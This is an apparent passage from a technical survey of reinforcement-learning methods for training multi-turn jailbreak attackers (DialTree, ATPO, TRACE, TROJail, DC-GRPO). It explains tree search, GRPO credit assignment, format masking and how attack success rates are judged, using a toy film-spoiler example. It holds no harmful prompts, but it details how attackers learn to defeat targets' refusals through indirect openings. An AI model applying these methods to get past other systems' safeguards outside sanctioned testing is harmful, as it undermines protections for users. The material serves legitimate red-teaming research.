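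That explanation doesn't apply to DialTree's ablation, because the version with separate dialogues could also use up to 32 dialogues. If the tree itself caused the improvement there, it must have helped in another way, perhaps through comparisons between dialogues that share an opening.

TreeRL's method took about twice as long as writing separate answers, because the model has to finish the first answers before it can branch from them. This should be less of a drawback in dialogue, where even separate conversations have to wait for the target's reply after every message.

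A dialogue also has fewer places to branch, because the attacker can rewrite its own messages but not the target's replies. *AT²PO* (2026) adapts the idea to multi-turn language-model agents, using entropy to guide a tree in which each branch is a whole turn. The full method beat the best earlier one by up to 1.84 points on average across seven benchmarks.

### Branching where the value is uncertain

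An attacker's uncertainty about how to word a message is a poor guide to where the tree should branch when every version would get the same refusal. ATPO (Adaptive Tree Policy Optimization) uses uncertainty about the outcome instead. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026) developed it for medical dialogue, in which a model questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer to a clinical problem.

ATPO trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much reward a dialogue will earn from its current point onwards. At each point, the questioning model writes *N* candidate messages, the simulated patient replies to them, and the critic estimates the value of each resulting dialogue. ATPO combines these estimates into an uncertainty score:

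U = α · | V − mean(Q) | + (1 − α) · variance(Q)

Here *V* is the critic's estimate before the candidates, and the *Q* values are its estimates after each of them, including any reward already earned. The first term is large if looking one turn ahead changes the critic's estimate, and the second is large if the candidates have very different *Q* values. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

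If the score is above a threshold, ATPO keeps all the branches. Otherwise, it keeps one at random about 90% of the time and keeps them all the other 10% to preserve some variety. Once the tree has reached a set number of branches, each remaining dialogue continues to its end without further branching.

This rule would avoid repeated work in the film chatbot example. If the chatbot gave the same flat refusal to every candidate, and the critic had predicted this, normally only one branch would continue. If one question got the chatbot talking about the last scene but it refused the others, all the branches would continue, whereas DialTree would treat both cases the same way.

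ATPO's savings come only in later turns, because it needs a reply to every candidate before it can decide which to keep. It does reduce the computation needed for shared openings by storing the model's intermediate calculations for each branch to reuse. But it also has to train the critic, and Guo and colleagues chose GRPO partly to avoid needing such an additional model.

Cao and colleagues report that ATPO outperformed other reinforcement-learning methods on three medical benchmarks, and that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with it slightly surpassed GPT-4o. Their simulated patient cooperates and answers from a fixed set of facts. A jailbreak target, however, may refuse, change the subject or give a reply that looks harmful but isn't, which would make it harder to train a reliable critic. The medical results are a reason to try the approach in red-teaming, but they don't show that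 it would work there.

### Following the most promising branches

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree gradually, returning more often to branches that have given good results while still trying some that it has rarely visited. Each new result updates the record of every earlier choice that led to it. DialTree, by contrast, extends all its open dialogues together, one turn at a time, and drops some at random when there are too many.

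*RedHit* (Sorkhpour, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) brought Monte Carlo tree search to automated red-teaming. Their research group, Cyber Science Lab, describes the method as a search through a growing tree of prompts for prompt injection. RedHit combines this search with written reasoning and Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs.

This use of the tree suits preference training because two branches from the same point make a natural pair. DialTree instead trains on a whole group of dialogues with their rewards, so it doesn't need pairs.

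A search that reacts to each result is also harder to run in parallel. Hou and colleagues found that Monte Carlo tree search produced about twice as many different answers to mathematics problems as separate sampling, but solved fewer problems with the same amount of computation. They point out that its many small steps are poorly suited to current software for running language models, which works best when generating a lot of text at once. DialTree's simpler expansion suits that software better because the attacker can write all the messages for a turn at the same time.

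### Testing without the tree

Guo and colleagues test the trained attacker without the tree to save queries, because a single dialogue needs at most five messages to the target, while a wide tree may need 340.

A tree would also make the success rate harder to interpret, because every branch is another attempt at the same goal. An attacker that succeeds in 10% of single dialogues would succeed at least once in 32 independent dialogues about 97% of the time. Branches of one tree share their openings, so they are not independent and the real rate would probably be lower. Comparing that rate with the success rate of a method that had only one attempt would still be unfair.

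During training, DialTree drops any branch where the attacker writes a malformed message or goes off topic, and continues with the others. A test has no tree, only a single dialogue, so the same mistake can waste a turn or end the attack. The attacker therefore has to learn to avoid such mistakes, and filtering them out of the training dialogues does not guarantee that it will.

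## How does the attacker learn from the branches that succeed and fail?

A finished tree contains up to 32 dialogues about one goal, each with a reward of 1 or 0. DialTree uses these rewards to update the attacker's weights with GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. When dialogues share their opening turns, GRPO also gives credit to single turns, even though its formula doesn't refer to trees.

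### Comparing a dialogue with its group

Success on a hard goal is more informative than success on an easy one, so reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward. Both ATPO and the older PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) get this estimate from a model called a critic. *DeepSeekMath* explains that a critic is typically about as large as the model it helps to train, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the end of an output gets a score.

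GRPO uses the average reward of a group of outputs instead. In DialTree, the group is the set of dialogues collected from one tree. The advantage of dialogue *i* is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − p) / σ

With rewards of 1 and 0, the average *p* is the group's success rate, and the standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose 8 of 32 dialogues get the film chatbot to reveal the ending. Then *p* is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. A successful dialogue has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a failed one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. GRPO applies a dialogue's advantage to every token the attacker wrote in it. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. In this example, the 8 successes add up to +13.9 and the 24 failures to −13.9.

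These figures use a σ calculated by dividing by the full group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by the group size minus one, another common convention, gives +1.70 and −0.57.

The advantages depend heavily on how many dialogues succeed:

| Successes out of 32 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
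| 24 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 |

When only one branch in a group succeeds, it gets a large advantage, which helps the attacker learn from rare successes. But if the classifier mistook a harmless reply for that success, training strongly reinforces whatever the attacker did to produce it.

Researchers disagree about dividing by σ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls it a bias because it makes a question's weight depend on its difficulty. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that leaving it out gives less weight to questions the model rarely answers correctly, which may be the most instructive. In DialTree, the positive advantages for a goal with one success in 32 add up to 35% of the total for a goal with sixteen successes. Without the division, they would add up to 12%. Since red-teaming is mostly about the goals that a target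 resists, the division seems useful.

### From advantages to a training step

For each token in a dialogue, GRPO calculates a probability ratio:

ρ = probability under the current attacker / probability under the attacker that wrote the dialogue

Training updates the attacker to increase ρ × A. This makes the token more probable when the advantage A is positive and less probable when it is negative.

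A single batch of dialogues is weak evidence, so GRPO limits how much one batch can change the attacker. It calculates the product a second time with ρ clipped to a fixed range, and uses the smaller of the two results. Guo and colleagues set the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token from a successful dialogue has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further brings no gain, and neither does lowering the probability of a token from a failed dialogue once it has become 20% less probable.

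This limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. *DAPO* (2025), which modifies GRPO, gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. The first can rise only to 0.012 before it reaches the limit. The limit for the second is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts its increase. An attacker may therefore be slow to adopt a rare wording that worked. *DAPO* raises the upper limit on ρ from 1.2 to 1.28 to leave more room for such tokens. Clipping matters only when training makes several updates from the same dialogues, because ρ is exactly 1 at the first update.

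The last part of the formula is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference attacker. GRPO estimates it for each token as:

KL = x − ln(x) − 1, where x = probability under the reference / probability under the current attacker

The estimate is zero when the current attacker and the reference give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the attacker's probability is twice the reference's, the estimate is 0.19. DialTree multiplies this by a small β, so the penalty is negligible next to an advantage of 1.73. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β 40 times as large, while *DAPO* drops the penalty.

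If DialTree's code resets the reference attacker to match the current one before every update, the penalty has no effect, because its gradient is zero when the two are identical.

The complete objective for a group of *G* dialogues is:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|τᵢ|) Σₜ Mᵢₜ · [ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.2)Aᵢ ) − β · KLᵢₜ ]

Here |τᵢ| is the number of tokens in dialogue *i*, and *t* indexes them. The mask *M* is 1 for most tokens and 0 for those that training should ignore. Guo and colleagues added the mask to solve a problem with the format of the attacker's output.

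### What happens at a shared turn

Many dialogues in a tree share the same early turn. The turn's words and the conversation before it are the same in each dialogue, so the attacker gives the turn the same probability each time. Training in effect adds up the advantages of all the dialogues that contain the turn.

Suppose *m* dialogues contain a turn and *k* of them succeed. The total weight on the turn is:

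k · (1 − p)/σ − (m − k) · p/σ = (k − mp)/σ

This derivation ignores clipping and the division by each dialogue's length. The term *mp* is the number of successes the branch would have if it succeeded at the same rate as the whole group. The turn gets a positive weight if its branch had more successes than that, and a negative weight if it had fewer.

In the film example, suppose the attacker tried four openings, and each led to eight of the 32 dialogues:

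| Opening message | Dialogues | Successes | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the main character | 8 | 4 | +4.62 |
| About the director | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| About the soundtrack | 8 | 1 | −2.31 |
| About the sequel | 8 | 1 | −2.31 |

The attacker becomes more likely to ask the question about the main character, even though half of the dialogues containing it failed. If the attacker had asked it in only one separate dialogue and then made a mistake, the question would have received −0.58. The tree lets the attacker distinguish a good opening from a bad continuation, even though only whole dialogues are rewarded.

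*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It shows that GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward model, which scores the steps of an output instead of only its end. The score of a shared segment is the average reward of all the outputs that contain it. The proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for every token in the group. For rewards of 1 and 0, the general result leads to the formula above.

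The effect can occur without a deliberate tree. When Sullivan and Koller trained a model on mathematics using groups of six separate answers, some answers shared an opening in all but 12 of 6,700 groups. Separate dialogues about the same goal probably share some first words too, but branches of a tree can share whole turns, including the target's replies.

This may be why the tree beat separate dialogues in DialTree's ablation. The version without a tree kept the format and topic checks, so the difference comes from the tree. Guo and colleagues did not test whether credit for shared turns caused it. *PTGPO* (2026), a method for ordinary multi-turn tasks, calculates the credit for shared openings explicitly and adds it to the score for the whole attempt. Removing that credit lowered performance by 11.3 to 19.8 points on three benchmarks. That makes the explanation more plausible, though PTGPO's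 explicit credit is stronger than the credit GRPO gives implicitly.

In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) grow several trees for each question. They compare each attempt with the others in its own tree and with those in all the trees, then add the two advantages. They show that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the comparison within a tree works much like preference training on pairs of branches. It makes the winning continuation more probable and the losing one less probable, and this effect is strongest when both outcomes are equally likely.

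DialTree grows only one tree for each goal, so the two comparisons would be the same. Ji and colleagues point out that a tree with few attempts gives an unreliable average, and DialTree's larger group helps with this problem.

### Where the shared credit goes wrong

One of the dialogues that opened with the soundtrack succeeded. Its later turns, which no other dialogue shares, get +1.73, but its opening gets −2.31. The attacker becomes less likely to ask about the soundtrack, and therefore to reach the follow-up that worked. This makes sense if the success was luck. But if that follow-up works reliably, training has steered the attacker away from a good strategy, because it could have learned to choose that follow-up every time.

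Sullivan and Koller consider this a flaw in GRPO because the effect grows with the number of outputs that share an opening. Suppose two openings each succeed half the time in a group whose success rate is 25%. If one has twelve dialogues below it, its weight is +6.93, and if the other has four, its weight is +2.31. In DialTree, the number of dialogues below an opening depends partly on pruning, including the random cap on open dialogues.

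Sullivan and Koller designed an artificial task to produce the problem. A small language model had to choose left or right four times. One path earned the highest reward, paths with the same beginning earned a negative reward, and all others earned 0.7. In one version of the task, models trained with GRPO found the best path early in training but had stopped choosing it by the end. They then divided each token's contribution by the number of outputs that shared it, and models trained this way chose the best path 75% of the time.

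The same change also improved the average score in three of four comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. In the film example, it would reduce the weight on the main character opening from +4.62 to +0.58, which is no more than a turn that appears in only one dialogue could receive. Guo and colleagues kept the ordinary weighting.

Dividing by dialogue length, which the derivation left out, changes the balance further. DialTree averages over the tokens in each dialogue before it averages over dialogues, so a token counts for more in a short dialogue. Successful dialogues tend to be shorter because they end at the first jailbreak. If all turns are equally long, and successes end after three turns while failures run to five, then the weight per turn is 1.73/3 for a success and 0.58/5 for a failure. An opening with two successes in eight would then have a positive weight, where it had zero weight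 without the division.

GRPO can therefore favour quick jailbreaks, even though DialTree's reward is the same whichever turn the attack succeeds on. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar tendency towards short correct answers in ordinary reasoning tasks, but says the effect on GRPO training is fairly small because the contributions of successes and failures roughly balance.

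### When every dialogue ends the same way

If all 32 dialogues succeed or all 32 fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group, however many target replies it took to produce. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs normally add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.

A group is most likely to be uniform, with all of its dialogues succeeding or all failing, when the goal is very easy or very hard. An attacker that succeeds in 2% of its dialogues would fail in all of 32 independent ones about half the time. With a 10% success rate, it would fail in all 32 only 3% of the time, but it would fail in all of a group of eight 43% of the time. The dialogues in a tree are not independent, so uniform groups should be more common than these figures suggest. Larger groups may have helped DialTree partly because they are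 less often uniform.

Training against a weak target also helps, because the attacker would have little to learn from a target that refused almost everything. About 60% of DialTree's dialogues had negative advantages early in training, so most groups probably contained both successes and failures.

*DAPO* discards uniform groups and samples more until the batch is full. Adding this step raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes. In DialTree, the same step would mean growing more trees and querying the target more often.

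### How the attacker forgets its format

In every turn, DialTree's attacker must write one label before its reasoning and another before its message. A program uses these labels to extract the message and send it to the target. After imitation training, the attacker almost always followed this format, but during reinforcement learning, the share of outputs that lacked the reasoning or the message rose to over 70%. Guo and colleagues call this format unlearning.

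DialTree prunes malformed branches, so frequent malformed messages soon leave the tree with few branches or none. If 70% of messages are malformed and the attacker writes four at each point, an average of 1.2 survive. After five turns, the tree would have only two or three complete dialogues instead of 32. With two messages at each point, an average of 0.6 would survive, and most trees would die out before the last turn.

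Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because GRPO applies a failed dialogue's negative advantage to every token the attacker wrote, including correct labels. If a polite question about the soundtrack fails because the chatbot didn't mention the ending, training also makes the labels around the question less probable. This was common early in training, when most dialogues failed.

Their hypothesis is incomplete because when failures outnumber successes, each failure counts for less than each success. With a success rate of 40%, each success has an advantage of +1.22 and each failure −0.82, and the group's total is zero. If labels make up the same share of every dialogue, the updates that make them more likely and those that make them less likely should roughly cancel too.

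Something else must make the label less probable. If the attacker already writes a label almost every time, the label's probability can fall much further than it can rise. Pruning may contribute too, because it removes malformed dialogues before training, so the attacker never gets a penalty for writing one. But keeping those dialogues might not fix this, since DialTree did worse without the format rule.

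### Adaptive masking

Guo and colleagues solved most of the problem by protecting the labels in failed dialogues:

M = 0 if the token belongs to a format label and A is negative, and 1 otherwise

In failed dialogues, the attacker still learns to avoid the reasoning and messages it used, but training ignores the labels around them. In successful dialogues, training makes everything more probable, including the labels. For the shared opening about the soundtrack, the words of the question still get −2.31, while the labels get +1.73 from the one success and nothing from the seven failures.

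To test this, Guo and colleagues compared adaptive masking with no masking and with static masking, which ignores the labels in every dialogue. They counted a dialogue as malformed if any of its turns was:

| Version | Labels learn from | Malformed dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | Successes and failures | Nearly 100% within 40 training steps |
| Static masking | Neither | Almost 100% after 60 training steps |
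| Adaptive masking | Successes only | Below 50% for most of training |

Without masking, the reward collapsed to almost zero. With adaptive masking, it grew steadily.

Static masking removes every penalty on the labels, but the attacker still forgot them, only more slowly, so penalties can't fully explain the forgetting. The attacker uses the same weights to write labels and messages, so changing how it writes messages can also change its labels. Under static masking, nothing corrects this drift.

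Adaptive masking reduces the forgetting because it lets training only make the labels more probable. That would help whatever caused the forgetting, so its success doesn't confirm the explanation that Guo and colleagues propose. Masking also doesn't eliminate the problem. If errors in different turns were independent, an error in 13% of turns would make half of all five-turn dialogues malformed.

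### Replacing GRPO with DAPO

Guo and colleagues also trained DialTree with DAPO to test whether their method depends on GRPO. DAPO raises the clipping limit, discards uniform groups and drops the KL penalty. It also gives all tokens in a group equal weight and penalises overly long outputs. Together, these changes raised the score on the mathematics competition from 30 points with plain GRPO to 50.

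The attackers trained with the same smaller setup as in the ablation study, and the table shows their success rates on HarmBench:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.0% | 58.0% | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| DialTree with GRPO | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| DialTree with DAPO | 67.5% | 88.0% | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The GRPO and DAPO versions of DialTree both beat imitation by more than 20 points. GRPO's 2.4-point lead over DAPO is too small to show that it is better, because when Guo and colleagues repeated DialTree's training five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the success rate on five commercial models ranged from 3 to 11 points. DialTree worked with either update rule, but DAPO's large advantage in mathematics did not carry over to this test.

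## Which turn of a dialogue deserves the credit?

Because GRPO applies one advantage to a whole dialogue, it can reward unhelpful turns and punish useful ones. Suppose the attacker asks the film chatbot about the soundtrack, then the main character, then the last scene, and the chatbot reveals the ending. Training reinforces all three questions equally, even if the one about the soundtrack contributed nothing. In another dialogue, the attacker might ask the same useful question about the main character and then demand the ending, which the chatbot refuses to give. Training then discourages both messages, although only the demand was a mistake.

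These errors partly cancel over many dialogues, because a question that has no effect appears in failures as well as successes. But the attacker then needs many dialogues with the target to learn which turns caused the outcome, a problem called credit assignment. A tree makes this easier because dialogues that share a turn can be compared. TROJail, TRACE and DC-GRPO instead use separate dialogues and calculate a different advantage for each turn.

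### Removing one turn at a time

*Not All Turns Matter*, the paper that introduced TRACE, measures how much a turn contributed by removing it from a finished dialogue:

1. Choose any turn except the last.
2. Replace its message and reply with a note that marks the gap.
3. Send the attacker's original last message again and let the target write a new reply.
4. Check whether the outcome has changed.

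The table splits the earlier turns of successful dialogues between its first two rows, and those of failed dialogues between the other two.

| Original outcome | Outcome without the turn | Type of turn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | Critical | 47.1% |
| Success | Success | Redundant | 52.9% |
| Failure | Failure | Neutral | 94.1% |
| Failure | Success | Harmful to the attack | 5.9% |

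By this measure, GRPO rewards more than half of the earlier turns in successful dialogues for a result that didn't depend on them.

The paper acknowledges that the test is only approximate, because turns can work together. If two questions about the main character each prepare the chatbot well enough, removing either one changes nothing, so both count as redundant, even though removing both might make the attack fail. The test can also overestimate a turn's importance when the last message refers back to it. "Does she go back there?" makes little sense without the earlier question about her home town, so that question may look critical even though the attacker could have reworded the last message to work without it.

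The test is also noisy because it uses only one new reply for each missing turn. The researchers set the target to choose its most probable words, which removes most of the randomness. Still, a reply that scored just above the threshold for success could fall below it after any small change to the conversation. Replacing the turn with an unrelated exchange would show how often this happens.

The test can find turns that hurt an attack, but it can't find good turns when a later mistake made the attack fail, because it always keeps the original last message. If that message was a blunt demand, the attack would probably fail with or without a good opening, and the test would count the opening as neutral. The 94.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly all turns in failed dialogues were useless.

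### Adding a reward for each turn

*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the score for the whole dialogue, which depends on how harmful the last reply is, and adds a score for each turn.

To find signs of progress, the researchers inserted extra messages into existing dialogues and left the attacker's other messages unchanged. Moderately harmful messages raised the average final score, but very harmful ones lowered it well below its original level. The researchers also compared the meaning of the target's replies with the goal, and found that the replies became steadily more relevant to it only in successful dialogues. The harmfulness of the replies was less informative because it rose sharply only at the end.

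TROJail combines these signs in a reward for turn *t* of a dialogue with *T* turns:

turn reward = H + (t / T) × S

*H* is the harmfulness of the reply, or zero if the target refused. *S* is the similarity in meaning between the reply and the goal, and it counts for more in later turns. TROJail standardises these rewards over all the turns in a group of dialogues. It then adds up the standardised rewards from the current turn to the end:

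advantage of turn t = outcome advantage + λ × sum of standardised rewards from turn t onwards

The number λ sets the weight of the turn rewards. Because the sum includes later turns, a preparatory question gets some credit for the relevant replies that follow it.

Plain GRPO averaged 81.43% across four targets and three sets of harmful requests, while TROJail averaged 86.23%. A version that inferred turn rewards from outcomes, without these two hand-written rules, reached 83.68%.

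The rules also create new ways to earn reward without succeeding. If the film chatbot described the music in the last scene, its reply would be close in meaning to the goal but reveal nothing.

*Not All Turns Matter* questions the rule about rising relevance. In successful dialogues with Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between the attacker's messages and the goal had a lower quartile of 0.52 in the first turn and 0.48 in the fifth. Xiong and colleagues, however, measured the target's replies. Both findings can be true, since questions that stay indirect can still draw increasingly relevant answers.

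### Dividing up the outcome

TRACE multiplies a dialogue's advantage by a different number for each turn. These multipliers average 1, so the total across turns stays the same.

In a successful dialogue, the last turn has a multiplier of 1. The multipliers for the other turns depend on how far the last reply's score falls when each is missing. Suppose a four-turn dialogue with the film chatbot has an advantage of +1.73. With TRACE's published settings, the calculation might look like this:

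| Turn | Fall in score without it | Multiplier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.56 | +2.71 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.73 | +1.27 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.70 | +1.22 |
| 4 | Not tested | 1.00 | +1.73 |

The third turn made no difference, but it keeps 70% of its original credit because the formula gives every turn at least 60%. The formula also standardises the falls within each dialogue. If the falls had been 0.02, 0 and 0, the first turn's multiplier would still have been about 1.57, so tiny changes in the classifier's score can move as much credit as large ones.

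For failed dialogues, TRACE compares each message with those in successful dialogues against the same target, instead of using the removal test. A message gets more of the blame if its harmfulness was unusual for that point in a conversation, or if it strayed too far from the goal.

To learn what successful attacks usually looked like, the researchers first trained an attacker with ordinary GRPO against each target. In successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 78% of opening messages were harmless and 80% of fifth messages were openly harmful. Against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 87% and 46%. The same message can be a mistake against one target and a good choice against another. This rule pulls the attacker towards strategies that have already worked, so it could discourage unusual ones.

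Finally, TRACE can subtract a small penalty from the credit of any turn that draws a refusal. For an attacker trained against Qwen2.5-7B, this penalty raised the success rate against that model from 88.5% to 92.1% but lowered the success rate against gpt-oss-20b from 66.2% to 41.4%. Learning what one target refuses seems to make the attacker less effective against other models.

### How much TRACE helped

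The table shows average success rates across three targets and three sets of requests, with one attempt per goal. Each row after GRPO adds one part of TRACE:

| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.01% |
| GRPO | 72.37% |
| Uneven credit in successful dialogues | 77.45% |
| Uneven credit in failed dialogues | 81.58% |
| Penalty for refusals | 84.96% |

Dividing credit unevenly added 9.2 points, and the refusal penalty another 3.4. The attackers in this test trained and played against the same target.

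The paper's headline claim, a relative improvement of about 25% over the strongest reinforcement-learning baseline, compares TROJail (69.97%) with a version of TRACE trained against two targets (87.10%). This overstates the effect of better credit assignment, because training on two targets may have helped too. TROJail also did worse than plain GRPO here, although it beat GRPO in its own paper. The 12.6-point gain over GRPO in the table is a fairer measure, and the 9.2-point gain from uneven credit is fairer still. The paper's confidence intervals account for variation across goals and repeated attempts, but not across training runs.

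The removal test adds few target replies. On gpt-oss-20b, TRACE used an average of 3.16 target replies per dialogue, compared with 3.08 for GRPO. TRACE applies the test only to successful dialogues of at least three turns, and many successes are shorter.

### Immediate and future credit

*MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces DC-GRPO (decomposed credit GRPO), which scores every reply and gives each turn credit only for rewards from that turn onwards. The dialogues always run for five turns, even after a success.

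The return of a turn, *R*, is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end. It equals the turn's own reward, *r*, plus the return of the next turn:

Rₜ = rₜ + Rₜ₊₁

The same is true of the group's averages, so subtracting them gives:

Rₜ − mean(Rₜ) = [ rₜ − mean(rₜ) ] + [ Rₜ₊₁ − mean(Rₜ₊₁) ]

The first bracket is the immediate credit, which measures whether the reply scored better than other replies at the same turn. The second is the future credit, which measures whether the rest of the dialogue went better than average. The paper's formula can also give later rewards less weight, but Park and colleagues did not use this in their experiments.

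Suppose a group consists of two three-turn dialogues with the film chatbot. In dialogue A, the chatbot gradually discloses more and reveals much of the ending in the last turn. In dialogue B, it nearly gives the ending away in the first turn and then talks about other things.

| Dialogue | Reward in turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

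The credit for dialogue A is:

| Turn | Immediate credit | Future credit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | +0.35 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| 3 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |

If training gave each dialogue one score based on its total, every turn in A would get −0.10 before scaling. That would discourage the question that finally worked, just because B started better. DC-GRPO gives this question +0.30 instead.

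DC-GRPO then scales the credit in one of two ways. Dynamic weighting divides the sum by its standard deviation across the group. Static weighting standardises the immediate and future credit separately before adding them. In this example, A's first turn gets −1 with dynamic weighting and 0 with static weighting, where its future credit fully offsets its poor immediate result.

However, future credit doesn't show what caused the later success. A's first turn gets +0.35 whether it prepared the chatbot or was an idle question that came before two good turns. DC-GRPO stops turns from getting credit for earlier rewards, but it doesn't identify the redundant turns that TRACE is designed to find.

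The method also depends on rewards before the last turn. If only the last turn could earn a reward and all dialogues were equally long, every turn in a dialogue would have the same return, and dynamic weighting would give the same advantages as ordinary GRPO. DialTree scores every reply but rewards only whole dialogues, so it would need to use those scores as rewards to benefit from the split.

### What the 98% figure measures

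Park and colleagues report their main results as ASR₅@3. This is the share of goals for which at least one of three dialogues succeeds within five turns:

ASR₅@3 = goals with at least one success in three dialogues / all goals

Across four targets with 7 to 9 billion parameters, DC-GRPO averaged 98.26% with dynamic weighting and 97.88% with static weighting, compared with 86.58% for SEMA and 86.23% for TROJail. Against gpt-oss-20b, the attacker with dynamic weighting reached only 11% on HarmBench.

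In TRACE's tests, allowing three attempts instead of one raised TROJail's average from about 70% to about 87%. DC-GRPO's 98.26%, which allows three attempts, is therefore not comparable with TRACE's 87.10%, which allows only one.

DC-GRPO's lead over SEMA has causes besides credit assignment. Park and colleagues copied TROJail's results from its paper and retrained SEMA because its code was not available. SEMA used an older and smaller attacker model than DC-GRPO. With SEMA's attacker model, DC-GRPO averaged 89.1% with dynamic weighting and 92.9% with static weighting, so its lead fell from more than 11 points to 2.5 and 6.3 points, respectively.

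A more closely matched test compared DC-GRPO with an attacker that applied the last reply's score to every turn:

| Credit | One attempt: training target | One attempt: other targets | Three attempts: training target | Three attempts: other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | 84.06% | 84.24% | 97.24% | 95.47% |
| DC-GRPO, dynamic | 87.82% | 88.66% | 96.84% | 96.64% |
| DC-GRPO, static | 87.41% | 87.51% | 98.57% | 96.67% |

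Dynamic weighting raised the success rate by about four points with one attempt but made almost no difference with three, since an attacker with a lower success rate can make up for it by trying again. With three attempts, the simpler attacker averaged 95.9% over all four targets, already 9 points more than SEMA, so most of the lead over SEMA does not come from turn-level credit.

Even the four-point gain may not come entirely from finer credit, because DC-GRPO learned from the scores of all five replies, while the simpler attacker learned from only one. But future credit did help in another test with three attempts, where leaving it out of static weighting reduced the success rate against the training target from 97.26% to 90.58%.

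### How a tree assigns credit

In DialTree, the weight of a shared turn depends on how often the dialogues containing it succeed compared with the whole group. If the choice of opening made no difference to the film chatbot, all openings would lead to success about equally often, and their weights would be close to zero. Comparing branches of the tree can therefore identify a turn that has no effect without removing it.

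TRACE keeps the last message fixed and checks whether it would have worked without an earlier turn. In a tree, the attacker instead writes new messages after each turn, so the result shows how useful that turn is as a starting point. This is more relevant to choosing the next message, but it also depends on how well the current attacker can continue the dialogue.

The tree's estimates are best for early turns, because more dialogues share them. In a full tree with two branches at each point, 16 dialogues share each opening, two share each fourth-turn message, and each final message appears in only one. With four branches and a limit of 32 dialogues, about eight share each opening and an average of two share each second-turn message, so a wide tree has less evidence about each message. TRACE and DC-GRPO can adjust the credit of late turns even when no dialogues share them.

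They also need fewer target replies than a wide tree. TRACE trained on eight dialogues per goal, or roughly 25 replies, while DialTree's wide tree can use up to 340. But the tree doesn't need TROJail's assumptions about relevance, TRACE's record of past successes or DC-GRPO's reward for every reply.

Each method did better than a version that gave every dialogue a single score:

| Method | Source of turn-level credit | Average gain | Attempts per goal |
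|---|---|---|---|
| DialTree | Success rates of branches | 8.6 points | 1 |
| TROJail | Rewards for relevance and harmfulness | 4.8 points | 3 |
| TRACE | Removed turns and past successes | 12.6 points | 1 |
| DC-GRPO, dynamic | Rewards from each turn onwards | 4.3 points | 1 |

These gains don't show which method is better, because the experiments used different attacker models, targets and requests. For example, DialTree trained against a 1-billion-parameter model and had to transfer what it learned to larger models, while TRACE's gain was measured on the same model it trained against.

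DialTree has not been compared directly with TROJail, TRACE or DC-GRPO. None of those three papers uses it as a baseline, and Guo and colleagues do not test it against any of the three methods. A fair comparison would give every method the same attacker, target, classifier and number of target replies. It could also test combinations of the methods, for example by applying TRACE's removal test to the late turns of a tree, where few dialogues share a message.

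## What counts as a success, and who decides?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals for which an attack got a reply judged a success. The same attacker can get very different rates against the same target, because the rate also depends on who judges the replies and how many chances the attacker gets.

### How DialTree's success rate works

Guo and colleagues test DialTree on 200 goals from HarmBench, none of which they used in training. The attacker has one dialogue of up to five turns for each goal. The language model GPT-4o then scores the target's replies from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts, but one such reply at any turn is enough:

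ASR = goals with at least one reply scored 5 / 200

The table paraphrases the judge's instructions and applies them to the film chatbot.

| Score | Meaning | Film chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines or steers towards acceptable ground | Won't discuss the ending |
| 2 | Gives a warning or general information | Explains how such films usually end |
| 3 | Engages carelessly, but with nothing plainly prohibited | Discusses the mood of the last scene |
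| 4 | Gives prohibited content, but not quite what the user wanted | Reveals the fate of a minor character |
| 5 | Fulfils the request completely | Reveals the ending |

The threshold of 5 is strict, because a reply with a score of 4 already contains prohibited content. Counting a 5 on any turn as a success makes the measure more lenient, since each reply gives the judge another chance to give a 5 by mistake. If the judge, GPT-4o, wrongly gave a 5 to 2% of harmless replies, and its mistakes were independent, a dialogue with five harmless replies would count as a success 9.6% of the time.

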